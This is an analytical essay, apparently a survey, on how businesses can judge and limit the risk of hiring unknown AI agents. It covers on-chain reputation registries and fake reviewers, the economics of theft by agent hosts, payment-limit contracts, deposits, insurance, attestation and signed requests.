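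A shared funding source can also make strangers look like one person. Crypto exchanges typically pay withdrawals to many customers from a few shared accounts, so two accountants who have never met could have the same first funder if they bought their first currency on the same exchange. The users of a platform that gives newcomers a little currency for fees could also share a first funder. The study's rule leaves out contracts, but exchanges generally pay from ordinary accounts, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them. Tracing money back through several accounts makes finding a shared exchange even more likely.

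Judging by the scores, not all the flagged reviewers seem to have been working for the agents' hosts. For agents on Ethereum with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 11 points, as one would expect if hosts were buying praise. On BSC, removing them raised the score by a median of 9.1 points. One group of 20 reviewers there wrote 21,863 ratings, 73% of which were exactly 70. That looks like automated scoring, which could be worthless without being meant to promote anyone.

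On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's claim to have paid is no sign of a genuine rating. But most of these claims cite real payments into the marketplace's escrow, so an exchange or a platform may instead have funded many real customers. The funding data can't show which explanation is correct.

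The paper's abstract describes the flagged reviewers as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour, which seems too strong for a rule based on who sent whom the first few cents. The main text more carefully calls them candidate groups. Liu also flags suspicious patterns among reviewers, but states that the flags are not a judgement that anyone acted maliciously.

The method can also miss accounts controlled by the same person, since a careful attacker can fund each one from a different exchange. Someone may not even need extra accounts to dominate the ratings. In Liu's data, a single account wrote 645 of the 980 ratings received by the first 10,000 agents.

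### What the designers left to others

The second draft of the standard on Ethereum's site describes the protocol's contribution as being "to make signals public and use the same schema". It doesn't claim that the average of all ratings is trustworthy. The designers expected other people to build reputation systems on top, including systems that rate the reviewers. To get an average from the contract, a user must now list the reviewers to include. If the company listed only three accounting firms whose accounts it knew, a stranger's rating of 360 would have no effect on the average.

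This division of labour is reasonable for a standard. People hiring bookkeepers need different scores from people hiring trading agents, and a formula fixed in a contract would be hard to change once hosts had learned to exploit it. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread argues similarly against building deposits into the standard, because a deposit wouldn't give most applications enough security without a way to verify work and settle disputes, and no single design would suit them all.

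Xiong and colleagues accept that the flexibility is intentional, and they revised their paper after hearing from the standard's proposers. They object that the flexibility depends on outside systems that have yet to emerge. A few services calculate their own scores, such as Helixa for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit from its scores. Any website that shows the plain average of all ratings next to an agent's name uses the registry in a way its designers warned against.

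The company also has to decide which reviewers to trust, which is similar to its original problem of deciding which agents to trust. Judging reviewers may be easier, since a few good ones could review hundreds of agents. But the company would need to find reviewers who had hired bookkeeping agents, and the registry on BSC had only 76 reviewers in total.

### Proposed repairs

Some of the fixes Xiong and colleagues suggest are fairly simple. A shared list of tags could set a unit and a range for each tag, which the contract would enforce. The contract would then reject a quality rating above 100, and nobody would average milliseconds with marks out of five. A standard test of whether an agent has a working file would let search tools hide the empty entries. Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested any of their proposals, though one software kit already encodes revenue consistently, and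 one modified version of the contracts limits every rating to between 0 and 100.

They also want each rating to cite a payment or task that the contract can check. This would stop people from rating agents they had never paid, but it wouldn't stop a host from hiring its own agent. The host could send 5.5 cents, the average x402 payment, from a new account to the agent's wallet, leave a rating of 100 and still have the 5.5 cents. Giving more weight to larger payments has the same flaw, because the host could send the same $1,000 back and forth between its own accounts. A marketplace that kept a percentage of every payment would make this more expensive, but honest customers would pay it too.

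The paper proposes dealing with Sybil reviewers by limiting the total influence of all accounts that share a funder, and by banning ratings from accounts in the same funding group as the agent's owner. Under this rule, the 80 accounts on Base would count as one reviewer if the software could trace their funding through the contract that paid them. Thousands of customers who funded their accounts from the same large exchange might also count as one reviewer. It would be better to let reviewers prove in some other way that they are separate people or companies, and the proposal allows an attested identity instead.

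Several contributors to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread want agents to risk their own money. One suggests that each agent put down a deposit that grows with the value of the jobs it accepts. If independent judges confirmed that an agent had done bad work, it would lose part of its deposit, and some of that would go to the customer. Registering 10,000 fake agents would then tie up 10,000 deposits. The compensation might be worth more to the company than the rating, but only if the deposit was large enough, since $500 wouldn't help much with a $40,000 loss.

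AgentBond, which its developer describes in the *ERC-8004* thread, works in a similar way on a test network. When a customer and an agent disagree, reviewers look at the request and the result, and two out of three can decide to take the agent's deposit. AgentBond also calculates a reputation score from completed jobs, payments and disputes. The developer writes that nobody can fake this score because every item behind it is a transaction on the chain. But a host could hire its own agent 30 times and approve the work each time, which would record 30 real transactions and no disputes.

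An agent can also escape a bad record easily. Ratings on one chain don't carry over to another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BSC and Base and found no correlation between their two scores. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's entries on different chains, so that a penalty on one chain stays with the agent even if its host later removes the link. The host could still abandon the whole identity and register the same software under a new number. An entry with no ratings may therefore belong to an honest newcomer or to someone hiding a bad record. The company can't tell which from the registry, but it can limit how much money the agent could cost it, which is the aim of *AgentValve* (2026).

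## AgentValve: limiting what an unknown agent can cost

A host can drop a badly rated identity and register a new one, so a bad record deters theft only if the host loses something by starting again. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. They distinguish an agent's protocol identity, such as its number and account in the ERC-8004 registry, from its economic identity, which is the person or company that bears the consequences if the agent cheats. The registry supplies only the protocol identity.

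### What a thief gives up

In the model, the party behind an agent makes the same choice in every period. It can work honestly for a fee, or it can steal part of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent and carry on with a worse reputation. Customers entrust more money to an agent with better ratings and a longer record. In the simplest version, a theft forces the agent to take a new identity, and reputations otherwise stay as they are. Six quantities then decide whether theft pays, counted here by the month:

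- v: the money that customers entrust to the agent
- v₀: the money they would entrust to a new identity
- f: the agent's fee, as a share of that money
- θ: the share it could steal
- k: the cost of starting again
- β: what a dollar earned next month is worth to the host today

```
honest work:                 f·v / (1 − β)
theft, then a new identity:  θ·v − k + β·N

N = the larger of  f·v₀ / (1 − β)  and  (θ·v₀ − k) / (1 − β)
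```

N is the value of the new identity, which the host can use either to work honestly or to steal again every month.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles $40,000 a month. With the percentages from Gatta and colleagues' simulations, it earns $2,400 in fees (6%) and could steal $28,000 (70%). A dollar received next month is worth 95 cents today, and a new identity would attract $4,000 a month.

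| | New identity costs $3,000 | New identity costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Theft now | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Cost of starting again | −$3,000 | −$5 |
| Today's value of the new identity (β·N) | $4,560 | $53,105 |
| Total from theft | $29,560 | $81,100 |

When a new identity costs $3,000, the host earns more by staying honest. The $2,800 it could steal from the next customers wouldn't cover the cost of another identity, so after one theft it would have to live on small fees. When a new identity costs $5, the host can steal $2,800 every month. Honesty and theft earn the same when an identity costs $1,660.

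Cheap registration doesn't always reverse the result. In the paper's simulations, a new identity attracts only 1% of the business that the best possible record would bring, or $400 a month here. Theft would then be worth $33,320 even if new identities were free, and honesty would still be more profitable. The result depends heavily on how soon customers trust a newcomer with real money.

In the model, customers notice every theft, and the agent loses its reputation. The first case changes if they notice only half of all thefts. The host could then steal once, work honestly afterwards, and have an even chance of keeping its old customers. If a new identity costs $3,000, that would be worth 28,000 + ½ × 45,600 + ½ × (4,560 − 3,000) = $51,580 on average, which is more than the host would earn by staying honest.

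### Why a good reputation can be tempting

A better reputation can make an agent's host more tempted to steal, because it brings in more money to take as well as more fees to lose. An extra $1,000 of business a month lets the host steal another $700 once, or earn another $60 in fees every month. If the host values next month's dollar at 95 cents, those fees are worth $1,200 today, more than it could steal. If it values that dollar at 90 cents, they are worth only $600, so the extra business makes stealing more tempting.

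Gatta and colleagues also found in simulations that making a cheat start again from nothing generally deterred more theft than letting it keep its long record with a lower rating. In an open registry, nobody can force a cheat to start again, so the host will choose whichever punishment suits it.

The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't come from real agents. In its model, all customers behave alike and nobody posts fake ratings. The simplest version also leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty look more profitable than it is.

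### Paying a stranger through people who know it

A buyer can also limit how much an unknown agent can steal. AgentValve, which researchers at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs proposed in October 2026, is a contract that passes on payments between agents and blocks those above a limit. It adapts Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces. The limit depends on links between agents. Each link has a capacity, the amount of money one agent trusts another with, and a buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of links with enough capacity.

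Suppose the company wants to pay X, a bookkeeping agent it has never dealt with. Two agents the company knows, an accountant and a translator, have dealt with X before.

```
company → accountant   $500        accountant → X   $200
company → translator   $300        translator → X   $100
```

The company can pay X up to $300, because the chain through the accountant allows $200 and the chain through the translator allows $100. The contract would reject a payment of $40,000. The chains only set the limit, and the company pays X directly.

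A payment of $250 works like this:

1. The company's software finds a route, or gets one from an outside service. Here it assigns $200 to the accountant's chain and $50 to the translator's.
2. The contract checks that every link on the route has that much free capacity.
3. In a single step, it transfers the $250 and reserves the capacity, so that nobody else can use it at the same time.
4. The company reports how the job went, and the contract adjusts the links.

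| Company's report | Links on the route | New link | Total capacity into X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Free again | Company → X, $250 | $550 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Free again | None | $300 |
| Bad | Permanently reduced by the amounts used | None | $50 |

A bad report doesn't recover the $250, and it reduces the company's link to the accountant from $500 to $300, even though the accountant took no part in the job.

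### A thousand fake identities behind X

Suppose that X's host is a thief who creates 1,000 Sybil identities and gives them links of $1 million to one another. The company could find a chain to any of them, but every chain would have to use one of the two links that lead out of the honest group, the accountant's $200 link or the translator's $100 link. All the honest agents together can therefore have at most $300 at risk with X and its fakes at any one time, however much the fakes praise and pay each other. *AgentValve* proves that this kind of limit holds for any network.

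X can raise the limit by doing good work, because each satisfied honest customer adds a link. The rule is reasonable, but it also lets a patient thief raise the limit before stealing, the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe.

The limit applies at any one moment, so it doesn't cap total losses over time. If a customer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the contract frees the capacity and the thief can use it again. Customers may not find bookkeeping errors, for example, until the end of the year. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up capacity that honest buyers need.

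The contract also counts only the payments that pass through it. If the company pays X a $250 fee and gives it access to the company's bank account, AgentValve cannot stop X from sending $40,000 to the wrong supplier. The company would need a separate limit at the bank.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by buying from honest agents through long chains and then leaving bad reports, which destroy capacity between the honest agents along the way. AgentValve makes an attacker pay honest agents before it gets any links into their network, and limits chain length. With chains of up to eight links, each dollar paid can destroy at most $7 of capacity between honest agents. The real cost may be lower, because the calculation ignores refunds and the value of what the attacker bought. A buyer can also block other customers without leaving a bad report, by reserving capacity, letting the deadline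 pass and reserving it again.

### How many honest payments got through

The researchers tested AgentValve on a simulated chain, using a network built from real Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept 12,527 transfers between owners of ERC-8004 agents, which gave 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. They treated every transfer as a purchase that satisfied the buyer, although nothing on the chain confirms this for any transfer.

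They then attached up to 10,000 fake identities to parts of this network. The amount at risk never rose above the original limit. Under two simpler rules, which based the limit on the total number or value of good reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This shows the program does what the proof predicts, but it is little evidence of how real thieves would behave. The simpler rules were easy to beat because neither depended on who had written the reports.

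The results for honest buyers are less encouraging. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most 0.00494 ether (about $12) between accounts linked by at least one chain.

| Longest chain | Most chains per payment | Payments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% |

For 44% of the payments, the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. Chains connected only 1.8% of possible pairs of buyers and sellers. If the sample was typical, fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen pairs could have completed such a payment.

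Payments should succeed more often in a busier market. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment succeeded at the most generous setting. But popular sellers could be a bottleneck. When 1,600 requests per block were concentrated on the same few links in a smaller artificial network, only 36.8% succeeded, even after buyers looked for a new route and tried again.

The Ethereum network was also fragile. Removing its most important link cut off 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the 50 most important cut off half. If an attacker could aim bad reports at those links, the dollar amounts would greatly understate the harm.

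A payment over one direct link used 168,741 gas, about three times the gas of an ordinary token transfer. At the fees the researchers assumed, 0.1 to 0.5 gwei, that costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum. At the 30 gwei Flight Recorder assumed in its projections, it would cost about $12.66. Direct links may be common, since 87% of the transfers were repeat dealings between the same two accounts. But the average x402 payment is 5.5 cents, so even the lower fees would add a lot to the cost of small purchases.

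### Who counts as honest?

The proof divides agents into honest and dishonest ones, but the company can't tell which are which. If the accountant is working with X, the company's whole $500 link to the accountant is at risk. The company can rely only on the capacity of its own links and on its own judgement of the agents at the other end.

AgentValve starts its network with a few agents called TrustRoots, which hold the first links and which it assumes are honest. A new buyer can make its first purchase with only a TrustRoot vouching for the seller. A dishonest TrustRoot could therefore send new buyers to its accomplices, and the proof wouldn't apply to their losses. Whoever launches the contract chooses the TrustRoots, and so has much the same power as the operator of an ordinary marketplace.

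After that, agents don't really set their own capacities. A good report on a $250 job automatically creates a $250 link, whether or not the customer would trust the seller with another $250. The published design has no function for withdrawing a link or for vouching for a seller without buying from it. A company that was happy with one small job might prefer to report that without vouching for other people's payments.

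### The price of being new

A new seller has no incoming links, so nobody can pay it. In AgentValve, it can buy its first link from a TrustRoot if that TrustRoot has capacity left to grant. A non-refundable fee of $100 buys $100 of capacity. A thief who steals that $100 straight away breaks even. But after one honest $100 job, the TrustRoot's link is available again and the customer has added another $100 of capacity, so the thief can steal $200 for the same fee.

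An honest newcomer pays the fee too. If it makes $20 profit on each $100 job, it needs five jobs to earn the fee back. To accept a first job worth $40,000, it would have to pay a $40,000 fee, so in practice it has to begin with small jobs.

Some burden of this kind seems unavoidable when agents can change their names at will. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a game in which strangers meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can take a new name whenever they like. They proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record. The average loss can be small, about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation if a tenth of the players leave in each period, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

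An entry fee can replace the poor treatment, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats will keep out poor but honest people. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) makes the same objection to systems in which people pay to form connections, because a price most people can afford is just a "cost of doing business" for a wealthy attacker.

Established members could vouch for newcomers instead. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes this for researchers. A member who vouches for a newcomer stakes some of their own reputation and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be fake or colludes. Each member can vouch for only a few people a year, and newcomers can take only small risks at first. An accounting firm could vouch for a bookkeeping agent in the same way. Newcomers who couldn't afford the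 fee could then join, but they would need to know a member willing to vouch for them.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would set each agent's budget according to how well it does in audits, a method that wouldn't require contacts. The paper leaves the details of enforcement to later work.

### Deposits and legal identities

A spending limit reduces the possible loss, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The company could also ask the host for a deposit, or insist on knowing who is legally responsible for the agent.

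| Safeguard | What it adds | Whom it tends to exclude | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentValve's limit | A cap on what an agent and its fakes can take at once | Sellers without customers or money for the fee | Nobody reports the theft in time |
| Forfeitable deposit | Money to lose, and perhaps to compensate the customer | Hosts without spare capital | The loss exceeds the deposit or falls outside its rules |
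| Legally identified host | Somebody to sue, and a name that is harder to replace | People who need anonymity or lack the right papers | The host has no assets, or no court can reach it |

The model in *Tempting the Agent* gives an idea of how large a deposit would have to be. If a new identity costs $5 and locking money away costs the host 1% of it a month, the established agent, with its $40,000 of monthly business, would need a deposit of about $12,300, or 31% of that business, before honesty paid. A new identity with $4,000 of monthly business would need a deposit of about 65% of it, because it has so little future income to lose. The simplified model exaggerates the difference because it leaves out any growth in a new identity's business, but an unknown agent probably does need a larger deposit for its size.

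Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit also leads an honest agent to put less effort into quality, because the cost of locking up the money makes extra business less profitable.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that pays the deposit to the customer. The host makes an exact promise, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and locks up money in a contract to back it. Its software records the agent's actions and sends the customer a signed hash after each one. A customer who thinks the agent has broken the promise puts down a bond and files a claim. The host then has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The customer gets paid if the record shows a violation, or if it is missing or altered. Otherwise the host keeps the bond.

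The researchers ran the system on Base and tested 16 claims there. On three sets of test tasks, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record approvals and other security details explicitly. The false-positive rate was about 7%, so honest hosts would sometimes lose money.

AgentValve can enforce only promises that a program can check, so "keep accurate books" wouldn't qualify. It also relies on the host to install the recording software properly, even though the company doesn't trust the host. All the customers covered by a promise share one reserve. If the reserve holds $40,000 and three customers each claim $40,000, two have to wait until the host adds more.

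Knowing the legal person behind an agent makes it much harder for the host to escape a court judgment or a ban by registering a new number. But it doesn't guarantee customers full compensation. Hua and colleagues note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer who paid $200 a month under such terms might recover $2,400 of a $40,000 loss.

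Requiring legal names also shuts out people with good reasons to hide them. Friedman and Resnick suggest a compromise in which a trusted body checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in each market. The body signs the pseudonym without seeing it, so it can't later reveal whose it is. For agents, each host could get one certificate and link all its agents to it. A host caught cheating couldn't get a second certificate, so customers could keep avoiding it without learning its name. But they wouldn't know whom to sue, and a banned host might still pay someone else to apply for a certificate for it.

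## Choosing an agent from its records

A spending limit reduces what an operator can lose, but it doesn't help the operator choose between two bookkeeping agents. To choose, the operator needs evidence, and the seven systems provide very different kinds.

| System | Who makes the statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Who can forge or withhold it | Does it need a blockchain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
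| Agent Flight Recorder | The host | The log hasn't changed since the host anchored it | Whether the entries are true and complete | The host, before it anchors them | Only if the parties have no record keeper they both accept |
| Sello | The service that the agent called | What that service says it received and answered | Calls to services that don't sign | The service, the token's issuer or the log's keeper | No |
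| TEE_HEE | A processor that Intel vouches for | A known program took over the account | Who supplied the words | Intel, or somebody with the machine and the right equipment | No |
| Apple's PCC | Apple and the makers of the hardware | The server runs software from the public log | Whether the software is safe and the answer right | Apple | No |
| Sable and other model checks | The host, or whoever repeats the calculation | Which model wrote the reply, with varying certainty | Whether the reply is right | The host can refuse a proof, and a verifier can lie | No, unless deposits back the check, as in EigenAI |
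| ERC-8004 | Almost any account | Somebody posted this rating | Whether the reviewer was a customer | Anyone with a few cents can fake one, and real customers can stay silent | Yes, as built |
| AgentValve | Buyers, through their reports | A limit on what honest buyers have at risk at one time | Whether the agent does good work | Buyers, and whoever chooses the TrustRoots | Yes, as built |

The party that knows most about an agent often has the most reason to lie about it, as with a host that sees every action but wants the business. A shop is independent of the host but sees only its own sales, and an ERC-8004 reviewer may have seen nothing. Sable largely avoids the problem of lying because a host has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim, but the claim covers only a calculation.

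The systems also cover different times. Flight Recorder, Sello and ERC-8004 preserve accounts of the past, while an attestation describes the software at the moment of the check. An agent may have changed its software since building up an excellent history, and newly attested software may be too new to have one. AgentValve's limit works even when a buyer has misjudged the seller, so it belongs in the decision alongside the evidence.

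### A procedure for deciding

1. Name the feared failure. "The agent might be untrustworthy" is too vague to check. "The host might swap the model" and "the host might copy our customer list" call for different evidence.
2. Choose evidence that would look different if the failure were present. A host that secretly used a cheaper model could still keep a perfect anchored log, so the log is no help with that fear. An audit of the agent's replies might be.
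3. Check who controls that evidence. If the host can write it, select it or pay for it, look for something from a party with no stake in the sale, such as a bank statement.
4. Look for missing records. If the host says it has done 300 jobs and shows logs for 40, ask about the other 260. The operator should choose which clients and dates to examine, because the host will choose the good ones.
5. Cap the loss. Set the limit at the bank or in the payment account, where the agent can't change it.
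6. Decide in advance what will end the arrangement, such as an unapproved software version, a missing receipt or a change in who holds the agent's registry entry.

An operator can set conditions for withdrawing trust much more easily before the work starts. After six months, the staff depend on the agent and will find reasons to excuse a missing receipt. The operator also has to be able to stop the agent's access. If the agent has its own passwords and payment card, the operator can cancel them in a minute without stopping the rest of the business.

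An operator can skip most of the checking if the possible loss is capped low enough, but needs very good evidence if nothing can cap it.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose 1,000 bookkeeping agents apply for a job, and 800 of them are sound, meaning that they work competently and won't steal. Suppose also that 95% of the sound agents have a clean record, but so do 60% of the unsound ones, perhaps because their hosts leave out the bad jobs. An operator who picks at random from the agents with clean records then has about a 14% chance of choosing an unsound one, compared with 20% if the operator ignores the records.

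```
sound, clean record:      800 × 0.95 = 760
unsound, clean record:    200 × 0.60 = 120
chance of soundness:      760 / (760 + 120) ≈ 86%
```

The operator started at 80%, so it has learned rather little from the record. Suppose the operator instead asks for a record that only 5% of unsound agents can obtain. Then 10 unsound agents pass, and the chance that a passing agent is sound is 760 / 770, or about 99%.

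The difference between 86% and 99% is larger than it looks. If p is the chance that the agent is sound, G is the gain from hiring a sound one and L is the loss from hiring an unsound one, the company breaks even when:

```
p × G = (1 − p) × L,   so   L / G = p / (1 − p)
```

| Evidence | Chance of soundness | Largest loss worth risking per $1 of gain | If the gain is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $4 | $4,000 |
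| Record that 60% of unsound agents can obtain | 86% | About $6 | About $6,300 |
| Record that 5% of unsound agents can obtain | 99% | $76 | $76,000 |

If a company expects to save $1,000, the hard record would justify letting the agent make a $40,000 payment, but the easy record wouldn't. These are upper limits, at which the company gains nothing on average, and a small firm that couldn't survive a $76,000 loss should stay far below the limit. However, the calculation assumes that every unsound agent causes the full loss, which probably overstates the risk.

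The number of unsound agents that can get the record matters much more than the number of sound ones that have it. If every sound agent had the easy record, the figure of $6.33 would rise only to $6.67. An operator comparing two kinds of record should therefore work out what a bad host would have to do to get each one.

The starting figure of 80% also matters, and it is probably the hardest to estimate. If only 20% of applicants were sound, the easy record would raise the chance that an applicant is sound to 28%, and the hard record would raise it to 83%. An open registry that lets anyone create an identity for a few cents could easily have a smaller share of sound applicants than an accountants' association.

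### Five records from one source

Before the company sees any record, there are four sound agents for every unsound one. The easy record multiplies that ratio by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. If an agent had five such records and they were independent, the company could multiply by 1.58 five times, giving about 40 sound agents for every unsound one, or a 98% chance that the agent is sound.

But suppose all five records come from the same logging program, and a host that can fake one can fake the rest. An agent that has one record then has all five, so the five together are no more evidence than one, and the chance of soundness is still 86%. If it counted the records separately, the company would think it could risk $40 for each dollar of gain when it should risk about $6.

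Partial dependence between records weakens the evidence nearly as much as full dependence. Suppose 90% of the unsound agents with one easy record can also get a second, while sound agents get each independently, 95% of the time. The ratio of sound to unsound agents among those with both records is then 4 × 0.95² / (0.60 × 0.90), or 6.7 to 1, only slightly higher than with one record. Treating the records as independent would give 10 to 1.

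Xiong and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence among ERC-8004 reviewers by tracing who had first funded them. Dependence can be harder to spot when the records come from different systems. A host might offer an anchored log, receipts signed by its own proxy, and a reference from a customer who had read the log. If the host falsified the log, all three could be wrong, even though they look like separate sources. Likewise, an attestation and a signature from the same sealed hardware can both fail if someone breaks into that machine.

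An operator can check whether two records are independent by working out who would have to lie, or what would have to break, for each to be false. If the answer is the same for both, the operator should count them as one record. The shop's receipt and the bank's statement for the same purchase are reasonably independent, since a host would have to corrupt two firms to falsify both.

### A two-dollar purchase

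The company's own agent is about to pay $2 for a business register extract from a data agent it has never dealt with. The risk is that the company pays and gets nothing useful. If a good extract saves $10 of somebody's time, and four in five such sellers are sound, the company could rationally risk up to $40, so it doesn't need any records to risk $2.

The agent needs a spending cap because it could repeat a $2 purchase a thousand times. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends placing hard limits, including spending caps, approved sellers and time windows, as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still hold if the software directing the agent goes wrong. Here the company might allow $5 per purchase and $50 a month, and stop using any seller after two useless extracts. Routing the payment through AgentValve would add 4 to 21 cents, or 2 to 10% of the price, to guard against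 a $2 loss.

A false extract can cost the company more than the price of the extract, though. If the company will rely on it before sending $40,000 to a new supplier, it could lose that money. In that case, the company should get the extract from the official register, however good the seller's ratings are.

### Access to customer data

Now the company is thinking of giving the bookkeeping agent a list of 20,000 customers, but it fears that the host will copy the list. A clean payment history would look much the same whether or not the host copied its clients' data. Ratings are little better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people may struggle to trace a leak to a particular agent and that reputation would be slow to respond.

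Evidence about the software is more useful. Before it releases the list, the company could require a fresh attestation, as Apple's devices do, from a machine in a data centre that the host can't enter. Someone the company trusts would also have to read the program to find out where it can send data. The most likely gap is an outside service that the host didn't mention, such as the language model's provider.

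No payment limit covers this loss, and nobody can take back a copied list. The company can still limit how much could be copied by replacing names with customer numbers, leaving out the fields that bookkeeping doesn't need, and beginning with 500 customers. It could also add a few invented customers with working email addresses that it uses nowhere else. If advertising arrives at one of those addresses, the company knows the list has leaked, though not necessarily who leaked it.

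For data this sensitive, the company should also insist on a host with a legal name and a contract that covers leaks. If the host changes the software without approval, the company's systems should automatically stop sending it data.

### A dispute between two companies

Suppose company A's purchasing agent asks company B's bookkeeping agent to pay a supplier, and B's agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster. Company A says it authorised only $4,000.

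Because each company fears that the other will change its account, the best evidence is something neither could have produced alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a delegation token, a statement signed by A that specifies exactly what B's agent may do. If both companies use Flight Recorder, B's log also includes the hash of the entry in A's log that recorded the request, so A can't rewrite that entry undetected.

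If B can't produce a token for $40,000, it has no proof that A authorised the payment. If B can produce one, A may say that a thief had its signing key, and the two would then argue about when A reported the theft. The token also doesn't show whether B's agent should have recognised the fraud, which depends on what the contract required of the agent.

Both companies therefore need to agree, before anything goes wrong, on who keeps the records, for how long, and who may read them. They could also require a person at each company to approve any payment above $5,000, which would have capped the loss here. Gong proposes collecting everything about a payment in one "evidence envelope", including the instruction, the budget, the quote, the payment and the proof of delivery, but finds that no common format has emerged yet.

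Since these two companies have a contract, they can name a record keeper in it and do without a blockchain.

### Signed requests

Most of what operators use in 2026 doesn't involve a blockchain. Websites decide many times a day whether to admit an agent, increasingly by checking signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for an IETF working group, describes the method. The agent's host publishes its public keys at a web address, and the agent signs each request and includes the address. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and applies its policy for that address. The guide *Verify an AI Agent* reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use the method in production.

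This lets a site recognise an agent it has dealt with before, even after the host replaces its keys, because the address stays the same. Meunier and Major note that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A host can also abandon an address and set up another.

The minimum signature is weak for payments because it can cover only the website's name. Anyone who intercepts a request signed this way can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours. A bank that accepts signed instructions should require the signature to also cover the page address and a hash of the content.

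### Card networks as gatekeepers

Visa also vets the agents. Its Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025 (Visa, 2025), has approved agents sign their requests to merchants. The merchants then check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents (VentureBeat). Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says this ensures a request "comes from a trustworthy source". Meunier and Major make clear that this kind of signature can't ensure that, so merchants are relying on how well Visa vets the agents.

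The network also enforces spending limits for each agent and restricts the kinds of shop where it can buy, which can reduce the damage, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025). PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026, which Visa expected to double within months. In Europe, the participants still testing include more than 40 banks, with over 85 other companies joining in November, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

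Mastercard concentrates on what the customer asked for. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. One signed record links the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, the customer first approves the arrangement with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Each party sees only the details it needs. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* was still a draft, version 0.1.

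Such a record would help if an agent with permission to spend $200 spent $900, but less if the customer had asked for "a good laptop" and disliked the agent's choice.

Visa and Mastercard earn money from card payments, and Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, so their confident descriptions of their schemes are also advertising. Both schemes mainly help shops decide whether to accept an agent as a buyer. A company choosing a bookkeeping agent learns little from either about the quality of the agent's work.

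### Credentials, registries, contracts and tests

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others, who can check the issuer's signature. An accountants' association could issue one to a host whose agent had passed its exam. In *Who verifies the verifier?*, Singal (2026) presents Indicio's case for giving agents such credentials. Indicio sells the technology. A credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks, and the host can leave out unfavorable ones because it chooses which credentials to show.

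Registries differ in how thoroughly their entries are checked. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five registries, including a central list of tool descriptions and Microsoft's directory of agents inside a company. It also covers Agent Cards, in which agents describe their own abilities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls the cards "fundamentally self-claims". In a certified registry, such as Visa's, someone can refuse or remove an entry.

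*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of special companies, called A-corps, through which agents would do business. The registry would list each company's owners and public keys. A customer could then check an agent's signature, much as a browser checks a website's certificate, and find out whom to hold responsible. The proposal doesn't require a country to run a blockchain.

Operators can already rely on contracts for much of this. Gatta and colleagues note that established platforms can exclude a cheat, keep its transaction history, and ask for business documents or a verified means of payment. According to Gong, an agent in regulated finance can't become a counterparty until somebody has opened an account, passed identity and money-laundering checks, and settled who is liable. Those steps are reasonable for a bookkeeping contract but far too much for a $2 extract.

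An operator can also run its own tests on an agent, as companies already do with the agents they build. In *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026*, Caballero (2026) highlights a talk on GitHub's testing methods, which include made-up tasks and side-by-side experiments. A company choosing an agent to process invoices could give each candidate last year's invoices, whose correct answers it already knows, along with a few forged ones.

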